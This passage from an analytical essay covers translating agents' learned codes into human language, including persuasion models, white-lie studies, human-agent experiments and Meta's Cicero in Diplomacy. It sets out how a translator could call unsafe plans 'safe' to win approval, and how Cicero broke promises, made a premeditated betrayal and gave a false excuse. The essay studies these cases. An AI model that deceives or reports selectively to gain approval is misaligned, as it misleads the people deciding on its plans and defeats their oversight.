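expected reward with the translator ≥ expected reward in a shared language − √(2*D*)

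The proof compares a listener who understands the original vector with one who reads the phrase. It needs a simpler measure of distance, the "gap" between two beliefs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event.

1. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality says that the gap is at most √(KL ÷ 2). Jensen's inequality, another standard result, extends this to averages, so the average gap is at most √(*D* ÷ 2).
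2. Take the action that the first listener would choose, and recalculate its expected reward using the belief from the phrase. Since all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the answer changes by at most the gap.
3. The second listener chooses the best action according to the belief from the phrase. By that belief, their action is at least as good as the first listener's.
4. Now recalculate the second listener's expected reward using the belief from the vector, which is the correct one. Again, the answer changes by at most the gap.

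The second listener therefore loses at most two gaps, and 2 × √(*D* ÷ 2) = √(2*D*).

The strength of this guarantee depends heavily on *D*. In the earlier crossing example, "in the intersection" was 0.005 away from the vector's belief, so the listener loses at most about 0.1, a tenth of the possible range. "OK" was 0.50 away, which gives a limit of 1.0. No listener can lose more than that, so the proposition is uninformative once *D* reaches a half. For "hexagon" and "many", the limit is √(2 × 0.69), or 1.18, which is more than the maximum reward of 1.

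The gap between "hexagon" and "many" is one half, so the proposition's bound, twice the gap, is 1. A better proof could not lower the bound in this case, because a listener who always pulls "small" on hearing "many" gets every hexagon wrong and loses that much. The proposition is useful when the human language has a phrase that nearly matches the message, but it guarantees little when there is no such phrase, which is when a user would most want reassurance.

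It also rests on assumptions that a real team may not meet. The speaker and the listener share one reward, which depends only on what each of them sees and what the listener does. The game ends after one message and one action, so a loss of trust has no later effect. The listener always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Andreas and colleagues call this a weak requirement, because the players' code can be poor as long as the listener makes the best of it. But a driver with a second to decide may not meet it.

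The listener also has to know how speakers use each phrase. Someone who has used a translator for weeks may, like the practised lever-puller, interpret its words differently from the players in the transcripts. A *D* calculated from those transcripts would then no longer describe what that person believes.

The proof also has a smaller problem. The score *D* averages over situations in which both the vector and the phrase are likely, while the proof averages the listener's reward over all the views the listener might have. The two averages agree in the lever game, where the listener sees nothing, but they could differ in the driving game, where the listener sees the road.

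### When the translator has a different goal

The listener in the lever game did better after learning the translator's habits, but experience doesn't always make a false signal useful. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* imagines a predator that copies the flashes its prey use to find mates. Once the prey adapt, they know that a flash is as likely to come from a predator as from a mate. They no longer believe anything false, but the flash is useless to them. The lever-puller didn't need to know whether "few" meant a triangle or a hexagon, because both need the same lever. The prey do need to tell a mate from a predator, because the two call for opposite responses, and the predator gains from the confusion.

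Economists have studied this kind of conflict in detail, and one example illustrates two of their main models. An AI agent proposes plans, 30% of which are safe. A person has to approve or refuse each plan and wants to be right as often as possible, so they approve it if they think it is at least 50% likely to be safe. The translator can tell from the agent's internal state whether the plan is safe, but its score rises with every approval, safe or not.

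In the first model, cheap talk, sending a message has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, and nobody can commit to using messages in a particular way. If the word "safe" won approval, the translator would show it for every plan. A person who understood this would ignore the word, go back to the original 30% and refuse every plan. Wolitzky's notes for an MIT course, *Lecture 4* (2024), give the general rule that no information gets through if the sender always wants the same one of two actions. Complete honesty is possible if the sender and the receiver want the same things.

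In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed cases where the sender's and receiver's preferences are neither identical nor completely opposed. The sender reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and in general more information gets through when their preferences are closer.

Suppose that danger on a road is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that a driver wants to match their caution to the danger. The translator means well but wants the driver to be 0.1 more cautious than the driver would choose to be. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the caution it prefers. If the driver trusted exact figures, the translator would add 0.1 to each. A driver who knew this would subtract 0.1, so the translator would add more, and exact figures would soon be useless. According to the equation in Wolitzky's notes, only two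 words remain credible: "low" for danger below 0.3 and "high" for danger above it. The driver responds with caution of 0.15 or 0.65. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the translator prefers caution of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it never gains by using the wrong word. If the translator wanted 0.25 more caution instead of 0.1, even these two words would not be credible.

So a translator that exaggerates for the driver's own good can tell the driver less once the driver knows it exaggerates. Even a purely self-interested translator can sometimes be informative. In another example from Wolitzky, a seller has two goods, and a buyer will buy at most one. The seller can't credibly say that either is excellent, but can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By the same reasoning, a translator whose only goal is to get some plan approved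 might be credible when it ranks two plans, but not when it says that either is safe.

### Selective reports and a careful reader

The second model is Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender chooses a reporting rule in advance, the receiver knows the rule, and the sender can't break it afterwards. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the model with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. In that example, 30% of defendants are guilty. The numbers are the same as in the example of the plans.

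The translator's best rule is to report every safe plan as "safe", and to report unsafe plans as "safe" 3/7 of the time and as "unsafe" otherwise. Out of 100 plans, 30 are safe, and all of them are reported as "safe". Of the 70 unsafe plans, 30 are also reported as "safe" and 40 as "unsafe". The person sees "safe" 60 times and knows that half of those plans are safe. That is just enough for approval (in the model, ties are decided in the translator's favor), so the person approves 60 plans, 30 of them unsafe.

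The person reasoned correctly. They knew the rule and why the translator followed it, and their 50% was accurate on average. The rule works because a person acts the same way over a wide range of beliefs. They refuse a plan when they think it has a 30% chance of being safe, and would also refuse it at 0%. The translator can therefore report some unsafe plans honestly without losing any approvals, and this makes the word "safe" credible enough to get other unsafe plans approved. Under this rule, the person can fully trust a report of "unsafe", because it is always true.

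| What the translator shows | How the person reads it | Plans approved out of 100 | Unsafe plans approved | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The truth about every plan | Correctly | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| "Safe" for every plan | Knows the translator's goal | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| "Safe" for all safe plans and 3/7 of unsafe ones | Knows the rule | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| "Safe" for every plan | Takes it at face value | 100 | 70 | 30 |

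A person who receives the selective reports makes 70 right decisions, the same number as with no report, but their mistakes change from refusing 30 safe plans to approving 30 unsafe ones. If approving an unsafe plan is the worse mistake, the person should require more confidence before approving a plan, which limits how many unsafe plans the translator can get approved. A person who required 90% confidence would approve about 33 plans, of which only three would be unsafe.

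Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, studied this problem with an AI that sends a report to a person who has to answer several yes/no questions. The AI wants as many "yes" answers as possible. If the questions are independent, the AI's best report leaves the person no better off than having no report, as in the example of the plans. If the answers are linked, the report can convey some useful information because it has to serve every question at once. Even then, it closes at most half of the gap between guessing without the report and answering every question correctly. In a six-question example, the person's score rises by about 26%.

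The model seems to fit a trained translator fairly well in one respect. The translator's reporting habits are fixed once training ends, much like a rule chosen in advance. *The Compliance Gap (2026)* makes a related argument about language models trained on human approval. Such training shapes a language model's whole policy for choosing words, and it rewards words that make users believe the language model has complied. The paper concludes that persuasion describes these language models better than cheap talk does.

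But users rarely know a translator's rule, and many will take "safe" at face value. Given the selective reports, such a person approves the same 60 plans as the careful reader, but is certain each one is safe, while the careful reader is only 50% confident. They would therefore see no reason to keep a backup or watch the plan being carried out. If the translator's training included enough people like this, its best rule would be the one in the last row of the table, which calls every plan "safe" and leads to 70 unsafe approvals.

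Under Sobel's definition, even the careful reader is deceived about 30 of the plans. For each one, the word "safe" raised the reader's belief that the plan was safe to 50%, when "unsafe" would have lowered it to zero. A receiver can have beliefs that are accurate on average and still be deceived in individual cases, provided the sender knows something the receiver doesn't.

### The case for a useful falsehood

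A translator with the same goal as its user has none of these motives, but it may still do better with a false phrase, because an accurate description can take too long to read. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction (2024)*, a book on planning systems that work with people, suggests that white lies could help when a human teammate would need too much time or effort to process the real explanation. It compares them to a doctor's use of placebos. When a false "in the crossing" makes a driver brake and avoid a crash, the driver's mistaken belief about where another car was a second ago seems a minor harm.

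Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, put such cases to 147 people, who imagined searching a building after an earthquake with one teammate. In one scenario, the teammate asks why the searcher is taking a roundabout route. The reason is that rubble blocks several places, and the teammate would need to hear about all of them to understand the route. It would be quicker to say, falsely, that a door on the left is blocked. A third of the participants judged this lie between human teammates, a third judged a robot telling it to a human, and the rest imagined telling it to a robot. About 60% of those with a robot teammate approved of the lie. Approval largely disappeared when the teammate was going to find out, except among those who would be lying to a robot. Participants split into two camps over another scenario, in which the searcher falsely reports an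 area as already searched to steer the teammate elsewhere.

These are opinions about an imagined rescue, so they can't show whether white lies improve teamwork. The most useful result may be the response to a third explanation, that the left and right parts of the building don't connect in the upper part of the map. This explanation is short and true, and only 15% of those with a human teammate objected to it, while more than half approved. Approval was higher when a robot gave or received the explanation.

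Many apparent choices between a slow truth and a quick lie may have another solution, a true description that leaves out detail. In the lever game, adding "large" to the listener's vocabulary would let the team win every hexagon round without anyone believing the shape is a triangle. But belief matching alone would not reliably find this phrase. "Large" leaves the listener split between the triangle and the hexagon, and "many" leaves them split between the hexagon and the octagon. Both have a divergence of ln 2, because the score treats all uncertainty alike, whether or not it affects the decision. A translator could first look for the phrases that best match the belief, then use behaviour to choose among them. This would keep most of the practical benefit of behaviour matching without any false statements.

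A coarse truth about the world can still be an unfaithful translation. Chakraborti and Kambhampati told participants that the searcher had not used the fact about the map when planning the route. The explanation is correct about the building, but it is a made-up account of how the searcher reached the decision. This hardly matters to a teammate who only wants to know where to go, but it matters a great deal to someone checking how the planner works.

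In an emergency, a simpler option is to show "brake". A command gets the right action as quickly as a false "in the crossing" would, without asserting anything about the other car. But the driver learns nothing they could combine with what they see for themselves, such as a cyclist close behind. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, make this objection to bare recommendations in general. They propose that an algorithm instead pick out a few facts about each case and leave the decision to the person.

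Guo and Spiess compare "sophisticated" readers, who know the algorithm's rule for choosing facts and so also learn from what it left out, with "naive" readers, who take the facts at face value. A selection designed for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones, and finding the best such selection can be computationally intractable. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the reader's losses by more than half compared with always showing the same ten. It also did better than showing all 43 characteristics other than price, because some true facts about an unusual home push a reader's estimate the wrong way.

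The readers in the simulation were equations that shared the algorithm's goal. Guo and Spiess point out that an algorithm with a different goal could mislead people by leaving out the most relevant facts. Selecting facts for their effect is also a mild form of behaviour matching, but a person can check each fact, and whatever they learn from it is still true when they face a different decision.

A false phrase is useful only for the decision it was chosen for. Suppose the listener has to fetch a lid that fits the shape after pulling the lever. If the translator has shown "few" for a hexagon, a new listener will always bring a triangular lid, whereas one who saw "many" has an even chance of bringing the right one. The translator's score could include lids, but not every later use of a belief. Andreas and colleagues preferred belief matching partly because they wanted users to form true beliefs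 about how a system represents the world, and people need such beliefs most when something unexpected happens.

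## People working with agents through a learned code

Andreas and colleagues tested their translator only on simulated listeners and replayed games. In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (2022), Karten, Tucker and colleagues teamed about 200 online workers with agents that had invented their own code. The workers had to learn the code by using it in one game, while in the other a program turned it into warning signs.

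### Tokens that have neighbours

Agents with a fixed vocabulary usually send one-hot symbols, which are lists of zeros with a single 1, such as (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0). Any two of these lists are equally far apart, so a person who knows what two symbols mean can't tell from the lists which one a third is closer to in meaning.

Prototype tokens also form a small fixed vocabulary, but their positions can reflect their meanings. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, gave each agent a table in which each row of numbers is one token's position. The agent scores the rows according to what it sees and sends the one with the highest score. Training adjusts both the positions and the scoring, so tokens can move to where they increase the team's reward.

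One of their games shows why related tokens end up close together. A speaker had to direct a listener to one of nine landmarks, arranged in three groups of three, while random noise distorted the messages. The penalty was small for going to a neighbouring landmark and large for going to the wrong group. Training moved tokens for the same group closer together and tokens for different groups farther apart, so the noise mostly sent the listener to the wrong landmark within the right group. In another game, the researchers sent a listener the average of two tokens, and the listener often went to a point midway between the places those tokens referred to.

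Tucker and colleagues also tested whether people could read such tokens. Their agents had learned ten tokens for ten kinds of picture, six of animals and four of vehicles. People saw a chart with eight tokens labelled in English and one unlabelled, and chose which of two pictures the unlabelled one stood for. They were right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So they understood something about a token nobody had explained, but the test was coarse. The agents had lost far more reward for confusing an animal with a vehicle than for confusing two animals. Since one picture showed an animal and the other a vehicle, people only had to notice which group the unlabelled token was near.

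### Finding a lost child

In the game Parent and Lost Child, a parent who can see only nearby cells has to reach a child somewhere on a grid, and the child can send one token. Karten and colleagues found that agents trained on a nine-by-nine grid used nine tokens, each for a different patch of about nine cells. Tokens that were close together tended to refer to nearby patches, and the distance between two tokens accounted for about half of the variation in distance on the grid.

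Participants saw the tokens as numbered points on a flat map, but nobody told them what the numbers meant. Positions on the map did not match positions on the grid. For example, two neighbouring tokens at the bottom right of the map both referred to places near the top of the grid. Still, someone who had worked out a few tokens could guess the others from their positions on the map. One-hot symbols have no natural layout, so the comparison group saw the same map with the meanings shuffled differently for each person, and a token's position told them nothing about its meaning.

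Karten and colleagues recruited 106 people and removed 30 who did not finish or failed an attention check. Each of the remaining 76 played 20 rounds as the parent and 20 as the child. As the parent, they saw one token lit up and steered with the arrow keys. As the child, they chose a token, then watched a replay of where the agent went. A round ended after 20 steps if the parent hadn't found the child.

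| Average steps to the child (fewer is better) | Prototype tokens | One-hot tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Both roles together | 12.74 | 13.64 |
| Person sends, agent searches | 13.09 | 14.54 |
| Agent sends, person searches (implied by the rows above) | about 12.4 | about 12.7 |

Prototype tokens clearly helped only when the person sent the messages. Karten and colleagues suggest that a person who gets an unhelpful message keeps exploring, while an agent follows the token, so a badly chosen token does more harm when an agent receives it. They may be right, but receiving tokens while searching is the role closest to reading a translation, and the experiment gives no clear evidence that people in that role understood prototype tokens better than arbitrary ones.

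The evidence of learning over time is also indirect. Scores did not visibly improve from round to round. People did make decisions faster, and as senders they sped up more with prototype tokens, but someone who has settled on a wrong meaning also gets faster. The lower step count is better evidence that people learned part of the code, since the two groups differed only in what the tokens meant.

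### Warning signs at the junction

The other experiment used a version of the junction game in which no car can see any other. A person drove one car along a fixed route by choosing "go" or "brake", among five to nine cars driven by agents. The participants didn't have to learn the code, because a "ghost" program decoded the agents' tokens and drew black caution triangles on the road. The program also handled the person's messages to the agents.

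The tokens in this game stood for several locations at once, often places along the same lane, so the ghost represented a car's position as a set of probabilities, and the triangles showed how likely each cell was to contain a car. In effect, the screen displayed a listener's belief directly, with no need for a phrase that would produce it. But the triangles could not show whether a car was about to move or brake, because agents sent the same token in both cases. The agents could manage with that because they remembered earlier messages and all followed the same driving policy, which a human driver doesn't know.

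Karten and colleagues studied how many messages a person can use. They trained agents to send a message at every step, at about half of the steps, or at about 30% of them, reducing the agents' reward when they strayed from that budget. Many messages were unnecessary. Cars tended to announce themselves when they entered, and later they often sent a token that didn't correspond to any particular place. Of the 142 people recruited, 126 completed their sessions.

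| Message rate | People who got through | Average progress | Reaction time | Success of agent-only teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 74.6% | 11.23 | 1.12 s | 95.9% |
| Medium (50%) | 80.1% | 11.74 | 0.98 s | 94.7% |
| Minimum (30%) | 79.1% | 11.57 | 1.16 s | 93.1% |

Agents on their own did slightly worse with fewer messages, but people did better. Karten and colleagues treat reaction time as a sign of mental effort and suggest that constant messages overload people, while very rare ones are hard to remember. The reaction times form a U, with the fastest in the middle, although the paper calls it an inverted U. The three groups drove among agents trained under different budgets, so the cars may also have driven differently, and having fewer triangles to read may not explain all of the improvement.

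### Why a false warning would have passed

Neither experiment measured what people believed the agents meant. Suppose the ghost had learned where human drivers tend to pull out too early, and had drawn a triangle there whether or not a car was likely to be in the cell. More people would have got through, and the interface could have scored better on every measure in the table even though the triangle was misleading.

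False beliefs could go unnoticed in the search game too. A person might decide that token 4 means "top row" when agents use it for the top three rows. As the child, they would send it from the top row, and the agent would come. As the parent, they would go to the top row, see no child and look around nearby. The mistake might add a step or two, and no one could identify it from the scores.

Karten and colleagues had most of what they needed to measure this. For each token, they had charted how often an agent sent it from each cell of the grid. They could have asked participants to shade the cells where the child might be, then compared the shading with the chart. This would have repeated the 2017 comparison of beliefs, but with a real person's belief instead of a calculated one.

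### Training agents to stay close to human language

People need to learn less if the agents' code resembles their own language from the start. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) tried this in the game where one network sends a symbol to show another which of two photographs to pick. They alternated the game with ordinary image labelling, which taught the sender the conventional names of objects. Many of its symbols then matched English words, and people could take the receiver's place. But a word can help someone pick the right picture without describing it accurately. Tucker and colleagues mention a case in which the word was "dolphin" and the picture showed water. A person could choose correctly, but someone reading the log later would expect the picture to show a dolphin.

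Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, extended the approach to whole sentences:

1. Copies of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, play the game in text and tell each other what they see and intend. This produces about 1,900 to 2,550 example messages per game.
2. A program turns each message into a vector of 256 numbers, with similar sentences getting similar vectors.
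3. New agents learn the game by trial and error, sending vectors of the same size. They incur a penalty when a vector points in a different direction from that of GPT-4's sentence for the same situation.
4. To translate a vector, a program looks up the stored sentence whose vector is closest in direction.

Training minimises a single total:

total loss = task loss + λ × Σ [1 − cos(agent's vector, sentence's vector)]

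The penalty disappears when the two vectors point the same way, because their cosine is then 1. λ sets how much resemblance to English matters. Li and colleagues found that the agents can't learn the task when λ is too high, and that their messages don't come to resemble English when it is too low. Pairing messages by situation is safer here than with an independently invented code, because training pushes the agent's messages toward those GPT-4 would produce. But a vector can still depart from English where the added reward outweighs the penalty.

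Agents trained with example messages from GPT-4 did about as well as the best agents with unreadable codes in a game where three agents hunt stationary prey. They were faster than all the agents with unreadable codes in a harder game about finding and defusing bombs. Li and colleagues think the example messages helped the agents learn the task itself, because GPT-4 had played competently.

The translations were less dependable. When Li and colleagues kept four prey locations out of training, the agents could still report them, and three of the four published examples name the right cell. The fourth, for prey at (1,1), reads "Moving up to converge on prey location at (1,0) for capture". The English doesn't show whether the agent or the lookup had the wrong cell. The BLEU scores, which range from 0 to 1, don't help much either. Messages about (1,1) scored 0.41, while those about (1,3), where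 the example was correct, scored 0.27. BLEU measures shared wording, and the important error here is a single digit. The lookup also prints everything in the stored sentence, including the intention to capture, whether or not the vector encoded it.

The teamwork tests used GPT-4 in place of people, which made them rather easy because the agents had learned from GPT-4's own messages. Teams of one GPT-4 player and two trained agents took 8.5 steps in the easier hunting game, compared with 10.3 when the agents' code had no link to English. In the bomb game, teams using the English-linked code did worse, taking 23.2 steps compared with 20.3. Neither difference is reliable, because each condition had only 24 games and the results varied widely. Li and colleagues suggest that when a task is demanding, agents develop a code that suits the task but is harder for outsiders to read. If so, the code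 would be least readable in demanding tasks, where a human teammate would most need to understand it.

Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed the lookup. Their agents learn a small language that people wrote for the game, with compass words, for example, to say where an agent sees prey. A rule-based program describes each agent's view, and the agents learn to produce the same description while they learn to hunt. An agent therefore loses points for a false description, whether or not it helps the team. These agents beat agents that invented their own codes on all five games tested, with messages averaging 1.19 words. Learning the language helped even agents that could not send messages, apparently because it taught them what to notice. In one game, a version of Li and colleagues' method did no better than agents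 that sent no messages, but its messages had four numbers instead of 256.

The drawback is that someone has to write a language and a set of description rules for every task, and the agents can report only what that person thought of. With compass words, an agent can report prey to the north but not a plan to wait for a teammate. Toquebiau and colleagues inserted words such as "north" by hand and confirmed that the agents usually became more likely to move in that direction, but they did not test live participants either.

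There is also a trade-off between readability and brevity. In *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2026) cut messages to 32 bits, from 8,192 in Li and colleagues' vectors, and still got closer to a language model's sentences. When they pushed harder for compression during training, the agents finished the harder hunting game in 8.7 steps instead of 9.6, but BLEU fell from 0.65 to 0.62. These scores measure resemblance to text a language model wrote, and no person had to read the messages and say what they meant.

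Even models that start out fluent in English can communicate more accurately in a language they invent. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models described flags to each other in about ten characters. They identified 89% correctly when told to invent an efficient language, and 79% in ordinary language. A receiver that didn't know about the invented language did markedly worse, and a person reading the messages would be in the same position. In *HyLaT* (2026), language-model agents exchange most information as vectors but put short, critical points into English. People can read those points but still need a translation of the rest.

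### Measuring what a teammate believes

Some recent tests of teamwork measure how well agents understand people. In *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (2026), agents trained with language guidance chose the right subgoal almost 90% of the time, up from about 60%. They adapted to new instructions in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% for agents without that guidance. But an agent that follows instructions well may still send reports that people misread.

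Studies of what people believe about an AI teammate can also fail to show whether people understand its messages, because someone can correctly judge a teammate competent while misunderstanding what it says. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), participants began with assumptions about the AI's ability and revised them as they watched it work. Some tested it with moves that had seemingly obvious answers. A person could test a code the same way, by checking a message in a situation where they already know the truth. Researchers are still discussing how to study people's mental models of AI, and *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) proposed a workshop on the subject.

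The choice of task matters as much as the questions. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises ASIST, a series of US defence-funded studies in which AI helpers were supposed to reason about what their human teammates were thinking. The teams could do the tasks without such reasoning, perhaps even optimally, so good results did not show that the helpers had done it. Similarly, a driver at the junction who treats every triangle in the code as "brake" can do well without knowing where any car is. A better test would be to pause the game occasionally and ask the driver to mark where the other cars are, then set a new task, such as meeting one of them, in which braking at every triangle no longer works.

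## Cicero: game plans put into English for human allies

The drivers and search teams in the previous experiments shared a goal with their agents. In the board game Diplomacy, players share goals only for a while. Each of seven players runs a European power and tries to capture the map's 34 supply centres. Anyone who holds 18 wins outright. Before each turn, the players talk privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders at once. Two units of equal strength block each other, so most attacks need support from another player's units, but players are free to break their promises of support.

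Cicero, a program from Meta, played Diplomacy with people in ordinary English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how a planner chose Cicero's orders and a language model wrote messages based on them. The planner was the speaker, the language model the translator, and the human player the listener. The plans were already readable, since each was a list of orders such as "the fleet in the North Sea supports the army moving from Belgium to Holland". Anyone with the program's records could compare the English with the plan, which is impossible with a vector.

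Earlier programs that learned to talk by playing copies of themselves had succeeded at their tasks, but in language nobody could interpret. Meta instead trained Cicero's language model on 40,408 games between people, with about 12.9 million messages. In autumn 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiations. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. Meta did not tell the opponents they were playing with a program, and only one voiced a suspicion, after a game.

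### From planned orders to an English message

The planner had to predict what people would do. One model, trained on human games, estimated which orders a person would probably give after a particular conversation. Another estimated each player's share of the final score. The planner combined them by assuming that each player tries to maximise

expected score − λ × KL(player's policy ‖ human-like policy)

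This is the KL divergence that the 2017 translator used, but here it measures how far a player strays from human habits. The larger λ is, the closer the predicted play stays to what people usually do and the less it depends on the score.

Because the human-like policy depended on the conversation, one message could change the plan. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero, playing France, offers England a truce. If England agrees, the planner puts the chance that England will withdraw at 85%, and Cicero pulls its fleet back. If England answers with hostility, the planner predicts an attack, and Cicero sends the fleet against Edinburgh. If England agrees but asks Cicero to leave two of its own territories undefended, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies where they are.

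Cicero chose its own orders with a similar formula, picking those with the highest value of

expected score + 0.003 × log(probability that a person would give these orders after the same conversation)

A promise affects the second term, because people usually do what they have just said they will do, but the term has very little weight. Orders that a person would be ten times less likely to give lose about 0.007 points, when the average player's expected score is about 0.143. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) say in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that the term made Cicero prefer consistency with its conversations when several actions had similar value. By the same arithmetic, a moderately profitable betrayal would easily outweigh a promise. The model that estimated the score did not receive the conversations as input, so its estimates could not distinguish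 a betrayal from an attack that nobody had promised to avoid.

### Keeping the messages close to the plan

To teach a language model to put orders into English, the developers needed messages paired with the orders they expressed. The game records contained only the orders that players finally gave, which would be the wrong pair for a message if its writer had lied or later changed their mind. The developers worked around this in several steps:

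1. They looked for likely lies. A language model estimated how probable a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be at the start of the next turn, and they removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores.
2. They trained an "intent model" on the remaining turns to predict orders from conversations.
3. They used it to label every message with the orders that the two players would give if the conversation stopped there. To make the labels match the words more closely, they added a made-up exchange in which both players confirm their orders.
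4. They trained the dialogue model to write each message from its label, the conversation so far and the state of the board.
5. During play, they replaced the label with orders from the planner.

On 194 messages that the developers labelled by hand, the predicted orders included the ones in the message 97% of the time. The figure was 93% when the likely lies were left in, and 77% for the simplest version. The dialogue model still learned from lies, but as though they were honest messages. If someone wrote "I'll support you into Belgium" and then attacked, the label would ideally show the support, so the model learned to use that sentence when the plan was to give support.

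During play, the dialogue model received the orders that Cicero intended to give that turn, a choice that Bakhtin and colleagues write maximises honesty. It also received orders for the recipient, which Cicero chose from the recipient's plausible moves to benefit itself most. A typical message could therefore combine an honest statement of Cicero's plan with a self-interested request. Two expert players on the team judged draft messages in 126 situations and found 93% consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a language model given neither the plan nor the board state.

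Drafts then went through filters. A group of 16 classifiers rejected about 53% of drafts in the league games as nonsense. Another filter blocked a message if it made Cicero's planned orders seem noticeably less likely. This filter should stop Cicero from telling England "I'll protect you" before attacking England. The developers tuned it on 1,013 messages, of which 20 contradicted the plan. It caught 65% of the contradictions and also removed 24% of the other messages.

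A truthful message about Cicero's plan might tell a neighbour where the attack was coming, so a third filter screened messages for their effect on the plan. When the stakes were high enough, which the developers intended to be about 15% of the time, Cicero predicted how the recipient would respond to each of eight drafts and how well its planned orders would then do. It discarded the three worst drafts and picked at random from the rest. This is a mild form of behaviour matching. The filter could not write a lie, but it would remove an honest warning of an attack, and a falsely reassuring draft that the previous filter had missed would score well.

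### How an honest message could still mislead

The planner recalculated Cicero's orders every time Cicero sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn Cicero played the latest version. Suppose Cicero truthfully tells Italy that it will support an Italian attack. Austria then makes a better offer and the planner drops the support, but Italy still has the old message. The module that decided when to write took the conversation and the board as input, but not the plan, so a change of plan did not itself prompt a correction. To save time, the developers also ran each conversation on its own machine, and news from one player did not interrupt a message to another. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that messages could be "slightly stale" as a result.

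Promises about later turns were based on even less planning. The planner worked out only the current turn, and a model that imitated people supplied the moves after that. If Cicero wrote "I'll help you into Denmark next year", the sentence expressed what a person in its position might have intended, but Cicero had not yet worked out whether it would help.

Cicero could also mislead without saying anything false. The module that controlled when it wrote had learned from people when to leave a message unanswered. A player Cicero was about to attack might receive no reply, or a friendly and accurate message about the other side of the map.

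Some errors served no purpose. In a test game, Cicero asked Italy to move an army to Venice. It then said that it was "not a fan" of the move, and Italy pointed out that Cicero had suggested it.

### The dispute over premeditation

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to. Mike Lewis, one of the developers, went further and said it would "never intentionally backstab". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) searched the game records and concluded in *AI Deception* that this was untrue. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth.

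Park and colleagues' main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception, because Cicero had arranged the betrayal before it made the promise. Cicero won that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

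The order of the messages is strong evidence against an innocent change of mind. But the messages don't show which orders the planner had chosen when Cicero wrote to England. If the invasion was meant for a later turn, the current orders may have been harmless to England, and the promise may have come from the model that imitated people. If the invasion was meant for the same turn, the promise contradicted the plan and the filter missed it. Only a record of the planned orders at the time could distinguish these cases. In both, England believed something false that helped Cicero win. Cicero's design discarded messages that would hurt its own position, but had no comparable way to correct misunderstandings that helped it. Park and colleagues are right that the honesty measures failed England, though it is less certain that "premeditated" is the right word.

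They also say that Meta trained Cicero on a "truthful" subset of the data. Meta used that subset only for the model that labelled the messages, and trained the dialogue model on data that included the lies.

In another case, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to betray it first. The planner did predict other players' moves, so this could have been the reason. But the dialogue model received the planner's orders without the predictions and scores behind them, so it could not report why the planner had attacked.

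In the best-known example, Cicero's computers failed for ten minutes during a game, and when a player asked where it had been, it said that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. The statement was false, but it looks more like confabulation than strategy. People in the training data often mentioned their lives outside the game, and the developers had already blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet", to stop the model from inventing such a life. The filter that selected messages for advantage measured only their effect on moves. But Meta wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person in the league games, so a human-sounding excuse suited the experiment even if no part of the program was designed to make Cicero seem human.

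Meta did not dispute the claim that Cicero had deceived people. In a statement published in the Taipei Times (2024), the company called Cicero "purely a research project" and said it had no plans to use the research in its products.

### Counting broken commitments

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) organised 24 new games to measure how often Cicero misled people and whether it did so more than they did, which a few transcripts can't show. People filled 69 seats and Cicero filled the other 99, and between them they sent 27,665 messages. The human players knew that at least one opponent was a program. They marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie.

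Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally skilled. It also finished with more supply centres on average than people did, whichever country it played.

Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a broken commitment whenever a player promised an order, or agreed to one, and did not give it:

broken commitment = 1 if the promised order is missing from the player's final orders, otherwise 0

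A program translated the English into a formal description of moves and made the comparison automatically.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments found | Share of messages | Share the recipient took for lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 14.4% |
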